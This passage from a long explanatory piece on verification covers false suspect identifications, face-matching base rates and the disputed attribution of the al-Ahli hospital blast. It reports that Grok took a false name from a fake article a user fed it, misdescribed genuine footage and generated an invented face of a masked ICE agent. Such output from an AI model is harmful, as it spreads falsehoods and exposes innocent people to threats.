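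The FBI named Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev at about 6:45 a.m. Of the tweets that Starbird and colleagues collected, 22,819 repeated the accusation that Tripathi was a bomber and 4,485 corrected it, a ratio of about five to one. The collection had gaps, so these counts are incomplete. Corrections had started to overtake the accusation before the FBI's announcement, which ended the rumour within a few hours.

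Tripathi had died weeks before the bombing. His family wrote that his body was found on 23 April in the water off a park in Providence, Rhode Island, and Poynter reported that a dental examination confirmed his identity. Reddit's general manager apologised publicly and wrote privately to the family. In its apology, quoted in The World (2016), the company explained that it had banned personal information years earlier because users trying to identify strangers often picked innocent people. While Tripathi was still missing, his sister Sangeeta told Mother Jones (*My Innocent Brother Was Made Into a Bombing Suspect*) that the family had received no apology from news organisations whose employees had helped spread his name.

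### Benjamin Cohen and Channel Seven

On 13 April 2024 Joel Cauchi, a 40-year-old from Queensland, stabbed six people to death in a shopping centre at Bondi Junction in Sydney, and a police officer shot him dead. At 6:19 p.m. a senior officer told reporters that the police did not yet know who he was. Forty minutes later an X account with 37 followers and a history of antisemitic posts named him as Benjamin Cohen.

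Nguyen and Workman (2024), in *Benjamin Cohen was falsely accused of the Bondi Junction stabbings*, reconstructed the next 14 hours for the Australian broadcaster ABC. Two more accounts, each with fewer than 100 followers, repeated the name, and one cited "police sources". At about 11 p.m. Simeon Boikov, a pro-Kremlin influencer living in the Russian consulate in Sydney, wrote that "unconfirmed reports" identified the attacker as Cohen. He also posted the LinkedIn page of a real Benjamin Cohen, a Sydney university student. Overnight, mentions of the name on X rose from 125 to more than 72,000, although many came from people rebutting the claim.

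Boikov later defended himself by pointing to the word "unconfirmed". The BBC's *Sydney mall attack* found that many people who replied to the posts had assumed that Cohen was the attacker. It also explains how users could profit from guessing a name instead of waiting for the police. Boikov had bought a blue tick, so X showed his posts to more people, and users with blue ticks could receive a share of the advertising revenue their posts generated.

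At 6:05 and 6:15 on Sunday morning, Channel Seven's breakfast programme broadcast Cohen's name. Its news service, 7News, called him the "40-year-old lone wolf attacker". Cohen, whose LinkedIn page was circulating, was 20. Nobody at the network had spoken to him. Knox (2024), in *Seven settles defamation case after naming wrong man in Bondi Junction attacks*, reports that it did not have his number until his mother contacted the newsroom. Seven blamed human error and did not answer the ABC's question about where it had got the name. The police had not released a name, so the newsroom probably took it from social media, where tens of thousands of mentions seem to have started with a few tiny accounts.

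The broadcast then made the rumour seem authoritative. Police named Cauchi at 8:38 a.m., but 50 minutes later the account that had first accused Cohen posted a screenshot of the 7News report with the word "CONFIRMED". Cohen's father initially thought the screenshot was a forgery because he didn't believe a network would publish a name that police had not confirmed.

Seven settled Cohen's defamation claim within two weeks, on confidential terms, and called the identification "a grave mistake". Cohen's lawyer then asked the state's police commissioner to consider prosecuting the X users who had wilfully accused Cohen (Mackay, 2024, *Ben Cohen calls for police to prosecute social media users*). The police told reporters they had received no complaint. Seven had made a similar mistake in 2021, when it broadcast a photograph of Terrance Flowers, an innocent man, in a report on a child's abduction.

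### Ahmed al Ahmed and "Edward Crabtree"

On 14 December 2025 two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach and killed 15 people. At about 6:45 p.m. a bystander came out from behind a parked car, wrestled a gun from one of the gunmen and pointed it at him. The footage was on X about an hour later. Indicator estimates that by about 11 p.m. 7News had identified the bystander as Ahmed al Ahmed, a 43-year-old shopkeeper from Syria.

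By then, many people on X were calling him Edward Crabtree. The name came from a website called The Daily, whose domain imitated that of a real Australian outlet, The Daily Aus. An article there under the byline "Rebecca Chen" described Crabtree as a 43-year-old IT professional and quoted an "exclusive interview" from his hospital bed.

Atkinson (2025), in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, notes that the article said the attack began at 2:47 p.m. on Saturday, while police said 6:40 p.m. on Sunday. The article also said Crabtree pinned the gunman to the ground, but the video shows the gunman getting up and walking away. The site's domain was registered on the day of the attack, through an address in Iceland, and most of its links were dead or led to the same story about carbon emissions. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* adds that Marie-Laure Mathot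 of the Belgian broadcaster RTBF saw the reporter's portrait change every time the page reloaded. Looking up a domain's registration date takes about a minute, and here it would have been reason enough not to rely on the article.

Some people may have accepted the name "Crabtree" because they did not want the hero to be a Muslim immigrant. Several prominent accounts also falsely claimed that al Ahmed was a Christian or was born in Australia. According to the AI Incident Database, Netanyahu initially told journalists that the man who took the gun was Jewish.

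Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, found an exchange in which Grok correctly told a user that the hero's real name was Ahmed. After a second user gave it the contents of the fake article, Grok changed its answer to Crabtree and added that the prime minister had visited him and that he was in line for a bravery medal. It also mentioned Crabtree to someone who had asked about making a children's book. Its answers improved as users corrected it, but it still occasionally gave the false name. Anyone who used Grok to check the article may therefore have received claims that came from the article itself.

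Grok also misread the pictures. When users asked about the genuine video of al Ahmed, it called the footage an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, "possibly to trim it". The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*, an AFP report, lists further errors. Grok identified a picture of al Ahmed as an Israeli hostage held by Hamas and cited CNN among its sources. It said another scene from the attack showed a cyclone, and withdrew the claim only after a user pressed it to look again. It said a genuine photograph of a survivor with blood on his face was staged, and people shared that answer as evidence that he was an actor. Others shared an AI-generated picture of someone painting the blood on.

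Indicator searched the database of Community Notes, X's system in which users write and rate notes that may appear under posts, and found 358 notes about al Ahmed's identity from 14 to 16 December. More than 11% of all notes written on the day of the attack were about his identity. The facts were unusually easy to establish, since the correct name and the exposure of the fake site were both public about four hours after the attack. The count reflects how much effort volunteers put in, but not how many readers saw a note before they saw the false name.

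Many reports that named al Ahmed correctly still got his job wrong, calling him a fruit seller. NDTV reported that well-wishers sent messages to a fruit business in southern Sydney whose owners had never heard of him. *The Sydney Morning Herald* found that he owned a tobacco shop. An early report from the American broadcaster NPR, which Michigan Public (2025) carried, attributed both the name and the fruit shop to other news outlets and said that NPR had not verified his identity. That caution was justified, because the fruit shop detail was wrong.

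### Two men called Naveed Akram

The gunmen were Sajid Akram, 50, who died at the scene, and his son Naveed, 24. Before police released their names, the ABC quoted an anonymous official who identified one of them as Naveed Akram. IBTimes UK's *Bondi Beach Shooting Update* describes how people then searched social media for that name and found someone else.

The Naveed Akram they found was a 30-year-old businessman who had moved from Pakistan to Australia in 2018. People took a picture posted on his Facebook page in 2019, which showed him in a green Pakistan cricket shirt, and shared it beside photographs of the gunman. He received death threats and told followers in a video that he could not go outside safely (SBS's *Pakistani man falsely identified as alleged Bondi Beach gunman*). The ABC's source had given the correct name, but the name alone was not enough to identify the right Naveed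 Akram.

DW showed without comparing faces that the man speaking in the video could not be the younger gunman, because the gunman was in hospital with critical injuries. The two men also differed in age and country of birth, although few people knew those details about the gunman in the first hours.

Wise, Atkinson and colleagues (2025) traced two made-up identities in *False claims misidentify men as Bondi Beach shooters*. Posts naming a gunman as "Khaled al-Nablusi" used photographs of a writer with a beard added. Earlier posts had used images of the same man, under another name, in claims about a shooting at a US Army base. Other users shared a Facebook profile as proof that Naveed Akram was really an Israeli called David Cohen, but its blue button was labelled "Ernsage" instead of the "Add friend" found on a real profile.

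In another rumour, people cited the correct name as evidence of a conspiracy. Screenshots of Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term, seemed to show interest in "Naveed Akram" before the attack. EBU Spotlight found that searches in Australia rose sharply at about 9 a.m. GMT, more than an hour after the first reports of the shooting. Google Trends displays times in the viewer's time zone, and people in other time zones had probably read them as Sydney time.

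### The face behind the mask

On 7 January 2026 a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in her car in Minneapolis. X users uploaded frames from a bystander's video and asked Grok to remove the agent's mask. Grok generated an image of a bare-faced man in the same uniform, and by that night people were sharing it as a real photograph. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, found several versions, including one in which the man smiled.

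No program could have recovered the agent's face from those frames, because the camera had recorded cloth where the lower half of the face should have been. Two men with identical eyes and different jaws would have produced almost the same picture. If *V* is the visible part of the face and *H* the hidden part, then, apart from any hint in the shape of the mask,

P(*H* | frame) = P(*H* | *V*)

When only a person's eyes are visible, the picture contains no information about the rest of the face beyond what the eyes suggest. An AI generator fills in the rest by guessing, from the faces in its training data, how people with similar eyes tend to look. A better model would only make the guess look more convincing. Hany Farid, a forensics specialist at Berkeley, told NPR that an enhanced image can be clear and still be "devoid of reality with respect to biometric identification" (MPR News' *AI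 images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*).

Blur causes a similar problem because many different faces can produce the same few pixels, and sharpening software outputs only one of them. Enhancement can help when the detail is in the recording, for example when an analyst brightens a dark frame. If another frame or another witness's video shows the face uncovered, the identification should rest on that footage.

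The name Steve Grove began to circulate with the invented face, and NPR could not immediately establish its source. The name led to attacks on at least two men. Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, resembled the man in the AI pictures. He told PolitiFact he had never been to Minnesota, and told a local newspaper he never used the name Steve and had 20 inches of hair. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal. The other Steve Grove is the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. Misbar (2026) found an X account with more than 155,000 followers blaming him and the newspaper for the shooting. According to Lead Stories, one Facebook post included a telephone number and instructions to demand Steve Grove's prosecution.

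The gun-shop owner's resemblance to the picture was worthless as evidence because software had made up the face in it. That face's only connection with the shooting was whatever the mask left uncovered.

Reporters used court records to identify the ICE agent who fatally shot Renee Good in Minneapolis. Noem, the homeland security secretary, would not name him but said that a driver had dragged him with a car the previous June. NPR searched for a matching case and found Roberto Carlos Munoz-Guatemala, who was convicted in December of assaulting a federal officer in Bloomington, Minnesota. The court documents named the officer as Jonathan Ross, and Noem's department confirmed that this was the case she meant (Michigan Public's *What we know one day after the killing of Renee Good* (2026)). The *Star Tribune* had published the name first, relying on a person with knowledge of the case and checking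 that person's account against court documents (Sawyer, Mannix and Nelson, *Star Tribune identifies ICE agent who fatally shot woman in Minneapolis*).

The department never confirmed the name. Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* reports that the department said the newspaper should delete its story. But the department had confirmed which court case Noem meant, and the court documents supplied the name. NPR and the *Star Tribune* did not reach the name entirely independently, since both used court records of the same incident, and NPR's identification would have been wrong if Noem had confused two officers. But each step was on the record, so anyone could check it.

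### How many people fit

A match between a face and a name seems more convincing than it is because people forget how many others would also match. Take an illustration with invented numbers. A face-matching program wrongly matches one stranger in 10,000, and someone uses it to search photographs of five million people:

5,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 500 wrong candidates

If the right person is in the collection and the program finds him, he is one of 501 candidates, so each candidate has a 0.2% chance of being the right one. The odds rule gives the same answer, since multiplying the prior odds for any one person, about 1 to 5 million, by the likelihood ratio of 10,000 gives posterior odds of 1 to 500.

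The program is much more useful for checking one person to whom other evidence already points. If, based on court records, there was a 50 percent chance that a certain officer was the man in a video, and the man's face was visible, a match would raise the odds that it was him to 10,000 to 1.

Further facts about the person shorten the list quickly. Suppose that each fact is certain to fit the right person and fits one other person in 100:

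| Evidence | Wrong candidates expected | Chance that a remaining candidate is the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Face match alone | 500 | 0.2% |
| Face match and one further fact | 5 | 17% |
| Face match and two further facts | 0.05 | 95% |

The further facts used to narrow down the 500 lookalikes have to be independent of the face. Most of the lookalikes would be the same sex and roughly the same age as the person in the picture, so learning that he was about 40 would rule out a smaller share of them than of the general population. His workplace or a recent injury would rule out more. If the person is not in the collection, every candidate is wrong. The unmasked "agent" was always likely to be missing from it, because the face was partly invented.

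Names work in the same way. If 20 people in a city share a suspect's name, the first one found on Facebook has about a 5% chance of being the suspect. The real chance is probably lower, since police may have had the suspect's account taken down or the suspect may never have had one. People who searched for Naveed Akram had the correct name but treated it as if only one person had it.

### Checks that held up

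The most dependable evidence in these cases was records made before anyone was looking for a name. The Bloomington court file was about another incident, so nobody could have written it to fit the shooting. Records can also discredit a source, as the registration date of the fake news site did.

A second, independent identifier was often freely available. The two Naveed Akrams were six years apart in age. Channel Seven's own caption gave the attacker's approximate age, and Cohen's LinkedIn page described a student, so the 20-year mismatch should have stopped the broadcast. A second identifier counts only if it comes from a different source, so a profile picture and a name from the same Facebook page are one piece of evidence.

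Contacting the person named is quick, and a relative will often answer if the person can't. Steven Grove replied to PolitiFact by email the day after the shooting. A denial alone proves little, but it usually comes with details a reporter can test, such as where the person was that day. Al Ahmed's cousin described his wounds to *The Sydney Morning Herald*, and other footage showed people treating an injury near his shoulder. A lack of reply is not evidence of guilt. Tripathi could not reply, and his family were still looking for him.

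Official confirmation ended the rumours about Tripathi and stopped most of those about Cohen. But confirmation can be slow. The police took about 16 hours to name Cauchi, and Cohen's father pleaded with them on X to do it sooner. Officials may also refuse to name anyone, as in Minneapolis, or speak before they know, as Netanyahu did about the bystander. While they wait, reporters can look for records and prepare questions that an official can answer without giving a name, such as whether a particular court case is the right one.

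They also need to ask how an official knows. GZERO Media's *How did an entire country's media spread false news for a night?* discusses a false story that newsrooms said they had checked with two or three sources. The speaker points out that those sources may all have been police officers repeating the same information. An officer who was at the scene, or who has compared fingerprints, is a much better second source.

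## Saying who was responsible

A correctly located and dated video of an explosion shows where and when something blew up. To say who was responsible, an investigator also has to identify the weapon, find out who had one within range, and establish that they fired it. Whether they meant to hit that target and whether they broke the law are further questions. In Minab, the type of weapon was strong evidence of who fired it, because only one country in the war had Tomahawk missiles. In other cases, both sides have weapons that could have done the damage, and nobody produces fragments.

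Each step in this chain adds doubt. Suppose an investigator is 90% sure of the weapon, 90% sure who fired it if they are right about the weapon, and 90% sure it was an accident if they are right about both. The probability that the whole account is right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. A headline saying one side's misfired rocket hit a hospital is true only if all three conclusions are right.

### Headlines built on one side's claim

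At 6:59 p.m. on 17 October 2023, ten days after Hamas attacked Israel, something exploded in the grounds of al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City, where displaced families were sheltering. The health ministry of Gaza, which Hamas governs, blamed an Israeli airstrike. According to JURIST's *Suspicions Shroud Al-Ahli Hospital Blast Probes*, Israel's military took three and a half hours to blame a failed rocket from Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group that works with Hamas.

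By then the ministry's version had spread worldwide. *The New York Times* sent its subscribers the alert "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinians say". Reuters, citing Gaza officials, wrote of an "Israeli air strike" in its first dispatch. *News outlets backtrack on Gaza blast after relying on Hamas*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, gives both examples. Poynter (2023) quotes a longer *Times* headline that also gave a toll of 500.

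The *Times* then changed its wording in steps. One version, according to Lawfare, replaced "strike" with "blast" but still began "At Least 500 Dead". A later headline said Israel and the Palestinians blamed each other. The figure of at least 500 was no better verified than the cause and came from the same side. The ministry soon revised it to 471, while US intelligence estimated 100 to 300.

On 23 October the paper's editors published a note, which TheWrap quotes at length. They wrote that the first reports had attributed the accusation to Palestinian officials and mentioned that Israel was investigating. Even with these qualifications, they wrote, the early coverage "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas" and gave readers a wrong impression of what was known. They singled out the prominence of the claim in a headline, an alert and social media posts.

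The BBC's mistake was a correspondent's own inference. Jon Donnison, reporting from Jerusalem, told viewers that, given the size of the explosion, it was "hard to see what else this could be" but one or more Israeli airstrikes. Two days after the blast, the BBC accepted that it had been wrong to speculate in this way, but added that Donnison had never reported it as an Israeli strike (Press Gazette, *BBC News deputy CEO says broadcaster ‘doubling down’ on getting language right*, 2023). His inference depended on knowing what else could cause such an explosion. Weapons specialists later argued that a rocket falling with most of its fuel could produce a huge fireball and leave only a small crater.

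The *Times* and the BBC admitted to presenting or implying the Palestinian accusation on too little evidence, but neither said that the accusation was false.

Meanwhile, people were posting false evidence for both versions of events. Israel's official account on X posted a video of rockets as proof, then removed it after a *Times* journalist noticed a timestamp well after the blast. A user posing as an Al Jazeera reporter claimed to have seen evidence of a Hamas rocket. A screenshot of a fake Facebook page, on which Israel's military appeared to take credit for the attack, drew more than a million views. Michigan Public's *Fake accounts, old videos and rumors fuel chaos around Gaza hospital explosion* describes all three cases. Protests broke out across the Middle East, and Arab leaders called off their planned summit with President Joe Biden.

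### The light in the sky

An Al Jazeera camera was broadcasting the Gaza City skyline live at the time of the hospital explosion. The recording shows a bright object climbing, changing course and bursting in the air, seconds before a large explosion on the ground. Israel's military shared the clip three times on X, describing the object as a rocket that had misfired on its way to Israel. On 18 October a military spokesman, Peter Lerner, held up a printed frame from the clip on CNN and on the BBC.

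Others were more careful or read the clip differently. The same day, Michigan Public (2023) carried an NPR report that the video appeared to show "what could be a rocket" and that nobody could independently confirm the radar data Israel had cited. Al Jazeera argued that its own footage showed Israel intercepting a rocket. The specialists quoted in AFP's *Uncertainty still surrounds Gaza hospital strike* (2023) did not definitively rule out any scenario.

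On 21 October the Associated Press (AP) published an analysis of more than a dozen videos, along with photographs and satellite images. Its reporters matched the Al Jazeera view to an upper floor of the building that housed the channel's Gaza bureau, less than a mile from the hospital, and confirmed that the large explosion was in the hospital's direction. They concluded, and half a dozen experts agreed, that a rocket from Gaza had broken up in flight and that part of it had most likely hit the hospital.

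The Associated Press' *Rocket from Gaza appeared to go astray, likely caused deadly hospital explosion* also set out the weak points. Nobody had physical evidence from the site, and none of the videos showed a trail of light from the burst down to the hospital. Some experts were still impressed that the launches, the burst and the explosion happened within seconds of one another. But Israel fires interceptor missiles when rockets approach, so a burst in the sky just after a rocket barrage is less of a coincidence than it seems.

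AP had worked out correctly where the camera was and which way it was pointing. It could not get the distance to the burst from that one viewpoint. If a light appears at an angle θ above the horizon, its height *h* and its distance *d* along the ground are related by

*h* = *d* tan θ

and a single picture gives only θ. At 45°, the light could be one kilometre up and one kilometre away, or five up and five away.

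### The camera in Bat Yam

A second camera supplies the missing distance. Suppose two cameras stand a distance *b* apart, and the lines from them to the object make angles α and β with the line between them. The object's distance from the first camera is then

*d* = *b* sin β / sin(α + β)

Analysts have to synchronise the videos before they measure anything, so that the two frames show the same instant. If the clocks disagree by one second, a missile travelling at 600 metres a second moves 600 metres between the frames.

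Hours after AP published, an open-source analyst on X pointed out a livestream from Bat Yam, an Israeli beach town 62 kilometres from the hospital. From there, an object five kilometres to one side of the hospital appears about 4.6° away from it, roughly nine times the width of a full moon. The footage showed that the object in Al Jazeera's clip was much farther from the hospital than it had seemed.

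The New York Times' *A Close Look at Some Key Evidence in the Gaza Hospital Blast* (2023), published on 24 October, synchronised the Al Jazeera footage with five other videos, which showed the missile from north, south, east and west. The reporters traced the missile to a launch point near Nahal Oz, in Israel, and placed its explosion at least two miles from the hospital, above the border. It was launched after the Palestinian barrage that Israeli officials blamed for the hospital blast. *The Washington Post* reached a similar conclusion two days later, describing an Israeli missile that appeared to intercept a rocket over Israeli territory, about three miles from the hospital.

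The research group Forensic Architecture, based at Goldsmiths, University of London, later reconstructed the whole flight from two videos, one from a journalist's phone in Gaza City and one from a fixed camera in Tel Aviv. The analysts used the city's lights as fixed points to cancel out the movement of the phone. The missile turned twice in the air, as a guided interceptor can and an unguided rocket cannot, and burst at an altitude of five kilometres, 5.7 kilometres from the hospital. The hospital exploded eight seconds later. Debris falling freely from that height needs

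√(2 × 5,000 / 9.8) ≈ 32 seconds

which is close to the 31 seconds given in Forensic Architecture's *Israeli Disinformation*. Debris that the burst had thrown towards the hospital would have had to average more than 700 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound. AP's first analysis had put the gap at only three seconds, which would have required a higher speed still.

AP did not revise its analysis until November, although the Bat Yam video had surfaced on the day of publication. The new version was Biesecker's *New AP analysis of last month’s deadly Gaza hospital explosion*. CNN, which had also taken the object for a stray rocket from Gaza, corrected its report on 2 November. The organisations that had commented on the clip did different things once they knew about the other cameras:

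| Organisation | What it changed | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's military | Nothing; it told AP that it had not relied on the clip alone | A failed Islamic Jihad rocket hit the hospital |
| US intelligence | Nothing; on 24 October officials still saw a Palestinian rocket with "catastrophic motor failure" in the clip | High confidence in a failed rocket |
| AP | It dropped the clip | A stray rocket from Gaza was the most likely cause |
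| CNN | It said the missile was Israeli and unrelated | Only an independent investigation on site could settle responsibility |
| *The New York Times* | It ruled the clip out as the likely cause | A failed rocket was plausible, but the cause was open |

A spokesman for the US director of national intelligence told the *Times* that the paper and the agencies interpreted the video differently. Israel's military said that its Iron Dome air defence system had fired no interceptors at that time and place. Neither published a reconstruction to compare with the triangulated one.

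Forensic Architecture calls Israel's use of the clip disinformation, which implies intent. AP and CNN made the same mistake without any obvious motive, so the clip was easy to misread in good faith. But Israel's military had its own launch records and should have been able to find the error faster than a newsroom.

### One clip, counted several times

Before the correction, about a dozen sources had interpreted the clip as showing a failed rocket, but they all relied on pictures of the same object, and most relied on a single camera. They were the Israeli military, US officials, AP, CNN, *The Wall Street Journal* and half a dozen experts AP consulted. AP had shown those experts its own analysis, so their agreement was mainly a review of AP's work.

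We can use the odds rule to estimate the effect of this mistake, with numbers invented for illustration. A reader starts with even odds on whether a failed Palestinian rocket hit the hospital, and the clip, as people first understood it, is four times as probable if one did as if none did.

| How the reader treats the clip | Posterior odds | Probability of a failed rocket |
|---|---|---|
| As one piece of evidence | 4 to 1 | 80% |
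| As three independent sources | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| As withdrawn | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The reader who counted three sources believed the chance of being wrong was about 1 in 65. The correction removed all three at once. A reader who dropped only AP's analysis in November, because no other outlet had publicly withdrawn its own, would still have put the odds of being right at 16 to 1, or 94%, based on two readings of a clip that had no bearing on the hospital.

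Consulting more experts can reduce the risk that one person's misreading of the frames decides the conclusion, but it can't make the clip stronger evidence than it would be if someone read it perfectly. If the clip's likelihood ratio is at most 4, the combined judgment of a hundred analysts who look at nothing else also has a likelihood ratio of at most 4. In this case the analysts shared a viewpoint as well as a file, and the mistake came from the viewpoint.

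Once the clip is withdrawn, the reader should go back to 50%, not below it. The missile turned out to be Israeli, and some people took this as evidence that Israel had hit the hospital, but that missile burst kilometres away and could not have hit it.

It is also hard to tell how many of the other sources that agreed in this case were independent. Marc Garlasco, a former UN war crimes investigator, gave opinions on the blast to Bellingcat, *The Guardian*, CNN and the American broadcaster PBS, but these count as one expert's view. France, Canada and Britain joined the United States in judging that a rocket from Gaza was the likely cause. Israel told AP that it had shared its evidence with agencies in several partner countries, so outsiders can't tell how far these governments reached their conclusions separately. The French did give a reason that others could examine, judging the hole in the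 ground more consistent with a small Palestinian warhead than with an Israeli airstrike.

### What the site can show

Without the clip, the argument turned to evidence from the blast site. Bellingcat's *Identifying Possible Crater from Gaza Hospital Blast* (2023), published the day after the explosion, had located the apparent crater and labelled the analysis preliminary. Human Rights Watch (2023) went much further in a report of 26 November. Its researchers could not visit Gaza, but they examined videos, photographs and satellite images, interviewed five witnesses and consulted experts.

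The researchers used photographs to measure a crater about 90 centimetres long, 60 wide and at most 40 deep, far too small for a large bomb. In a video filmed 160 metres away, they heard a munition with a motor, which an artillery shell or a falling bomb does not have. The fireball and burnt cars were consistent with rocket fuel igniting other fuel in the car park, where another video showed a gas cylinder inside a vehicle. The researchers called a large air-dropped bomb "highly unlikely" and said that the evidence was consistent with a rocket of the kind Palestinian groups commonly use. They did not conclusively identify the weapon or determine who had launched it.

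Ruling out a large bomb doesn't rule out every Israeli weapon, so it helps to set the possible explanations beside one another:

| Explanation | Evidence that fits | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb from an aircraft | Israeli jets were nearby, and other explosions hit the area that evening | Small crater, and surrounding buildings still standing |
| Artillery shell | An Israeli illumination shell had hit the hospital three days earlier | Sound of a motor, a large fireball, and no marks typical of a shell arriving at a low angle |
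| Small missile from a drone or helicopter | Small crater and sound of a motor | No fragment pattern like that of common guided missiles, and no public evidence of such a strike there |
| Failed rocket from Gaza | Launches less than a minute before, sound of a motor, fireball and small crater | No fragments, and doubts about the fuel and the direction |
| Bomb already on the ground | Fire among parked cars | Sound of something flying in |

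The doubts about the failed rocket come from two analyses. In the first, Forensic Architecture compared a video from Netiv HaAsara, just outside Gaza, with one from Tel Aviv and tracked all 17 visible rockets in the barrage that Israel blamed. Each stopped flaring about four kilometres west of the hospital, after travelling a similar distance at a similar speed. An anonymous aerospace expert told the group that all 17 had probably burned all their fuel, which would weaken the explanation that unspent rocket fuel caused the fireball. But the analysis covers only the rockets visible in that barrage, and the *Times* had found launches from two positions. Forensic Architecture describes what happened at the hospital as inconclusive.

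The munition's direction is also in dispute. Earshot, a group that investigates sound, studied the change in pitch as the munition passed the phone that recorded it. Pitch rises as the source of a sound approaches and drops as it recedes. Earshot concluded that the object had very likely come from the east, while the rockets came from the west. Its director, Lawrence Abu Hamdan, told NPR that this reduced the probability of a western origin without ruling it out, since a failing rocket can change course (WNYC's *Questions still swirl around Al Ahli Arab Hospital blast in Gaza*). An acoustic expert whom CNN consulted thought the recording showed that the object was moving but did not show its direction. One microphone records how quickly an object comes closer, but working out its path takes assumptions about the rest of the flight, much as it does with one camera.

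AP's remaining evidence is uneven. Its point about the damage matches a separate finding by Human Rights Watch. Hamas and Islamic Jihad's Telegram posts announcing rocket fire add little, because the videos already show rockets going up and the groups would have announced a successful barrage in the same way. AP also continued to cite the Netiv HaAsara video, which shows a large explosion after a barrage, although *Le Monde* had concluded in October that the video showed a different explosion, more than 20 seconds earlier.

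Failure rates can't establish who was responsible. Human Rights Watch cites research, based on Israeli military data, suggesting that 10% to 20% of rockets launched from Gaza fail. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one of 17 rockets fails is 1 − 0.9¹⁷, or 83%, at the low rate and 98% at the high one. But a failed rocket can come down anywhere along its route. Israel's military said its aircraft had dropped over 6,000 bombs on Gaza in the war's first week. Both kinds of impact were common, so identifying the cause of this one depends on its details.

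Fragments of the munition would probably show who was responsible. In 2021 Human Rights Watch could attribute seven deaths in Jabalya, in northern Gaza, to a misfired rocket because its researchers visited the site and examined what was left of the munition. At al-Ahli, a photograph shows Gaza's bomb disposal police working at the crater, and a witness said interior ministry staff had taken all the shrapnel. A Hamas official promised to show the remnants to the world, but Ghazi Hamad, another senior figure, later said the missile had "dissolved like salt in the water". Munitions usually leave substantial pieces, and Garlasco said there had always been some in his 20 years of investigations.

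US intelligence reasoned that militants would have publicised Israeli fragments if they had any. The argument is fair and makes a Palestinian rocket somewhat more likely, but it is weaker evidence than a fragment would be, because people may fail to produce evidence during a war for other reasons. Hamas told Human Rights Watch that the fighting had slowed its inquiry. Israel has also withheld information. A military spokesman would not tell the *Times* how close its nearest strike had been, and the military has not released its activity logs.

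In an assessment updated in October 2025, Airwars still lists responsibility as contested. It says most investigations found that a rocket from a Palestinian group was the likely cause, but that without weapon fragments no one has reached a definitive conclusion. Forensic Architecture maintains in a later report that Israel has never supplied conclusive evidence for its account. These positions are compatible, because the most likely explanation can still be unproven. The death toll is also unsettled. Airwars has identified at least 63 people killed, as many as 27 of them children, and Human Rights Watch could not corroborate the ministry's figure of 471.

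### The letter about Hunter Biden's emails

The origin of a file can be disputed, just as the origin of an explosion can. In October 2020, three weeks before the US presidential election, the *New York Post* published emails that it said came from a laptop that Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic candidate, had left at a repair shop. Rudy Giuliani, President Trump's personal lawyer, had given the paper the material.

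On 19 October 2020, 51 former intelligence officials signed a letter about the Hunter Biden emails and said that nine others, whom they could not name, supported its arguments. Clapper, Hayden, Panetta and colleagues (2020), in *Public Statement on the Hunter Biden Emails*, wrote that the emails' arrival had "all the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation". In the next paragraph they wrote that they did not know whether the emails were genuine and that "we do not have evidence of Russian involvement", only experience that made them "deeply suspicious".

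They argued mainly that the episode fit Russia's aims and methods. They noted that Russia had hacked and leaked accurate documents in 2016 as well as spreading false ones. They also cited press reports that Russians had hacked Burisma, the Ukrainian gas company on whose board Hunter Biden sat, and that Russian intelligence had targeted Giuliani. Near the end they said they did not know whether the press reports were accurate.

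"Consistent with" means only that the evidence is reasonably probable if the suspicion is right. How much the evidence should raise the odds depends on how much less probable it would be if the suspicion were wrong. One would also expect an opponent's lawyer to release damaging emails shortly before an election if the laptop was genuine and Russia was not involved. As with AP's experts, the number of names added little, because all 51 people had signed one argument based on the same press reports.

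Some headlines presented the suspicion as a finding. The German agency dpa kept a "may" in *Hunter Biden email leak story may be a Russian plant* (2020), but the American site Political Wire did not. Its post, *Hunter Biden Story Is Russian Disinformation* (Goddard, 2020), appeared late on the evening of the letter and summarised a Politico report whose own headline made the same claim but attributed it to the former officials. The word "disinformation" also changed the allegation, because disinformation is deliberately false, while an "information operation", as the signatories used the term, could consist of leaking real emails. A reader of the headline would have concluded that the emails were fake, but the signatories had said they did not know whether they were.

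The letter also had a political purpose that its readers could not see. In a later interim report, the House Intelligence Committee, then under Republican control, called it a political operation to help Joe Biden win. The report quotes an organiser's email about wanting to give Biden "a talking point to use in response" at that week's debate. This motive makes the signatories less independent of the candidate than a reader might have assumed, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

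DKIM, a routine safeguard against forged mail, later showed that some of the emails were authentic. Like content credentials, it uses a signature that covers a hash, here of the message and selected header lines such as the sender and date. The mail domain, such as Gmail's, holds the secret key and publishes the matching public key.

With RSA, the usual method, the server turns the prepared hash *m* into a signature *s* = *m*ᵈ mod *n*, where *d* is secret. A checker calculates *s*ᵉ mod *n* with the public numbers *e* and *n*, and the signature passes if the result equals *m*. A forger without *d* has practically no chance of producing a signature that passes.

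In March 2022 *The Washington Post* reported that two security experts had run this check on a copy of the laptop's drive. Between them they verified nearly 22,000 of about 129,000 emails. They could not verify the rest, partly because many messages had no usable signature and careless handling had damaged some of the data. In June 2024 federal prosecutors used material from the laptop as evidence in Hunter Biden's trial on gun charges.

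A valid signature is overwhelming evidence that a message passed through a particular mail service with that wording. It is not evidence about the other 107,000 emails, or about who copied them and why. Hackers who steal real mail also get real signatures, so a valid signature is about as likely with Russian involvement as without it. The case for a Russian role is weak because nobody has published evidence of one, and the signatories had none when they wrote.

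### Publishing the working

AP's first analysis was wrong about its main piece of evidence, but its reporters had described the video, the camera's position and their reasoning, so a stranger on X was able to find the flaw the same day. Andrea Richardson, a war crimes investigator who had supported AP's first conclusion, also accepted the Bat Yam evidence. She told AP that such transparency "allows others to comment on and contribute to the search for truth".

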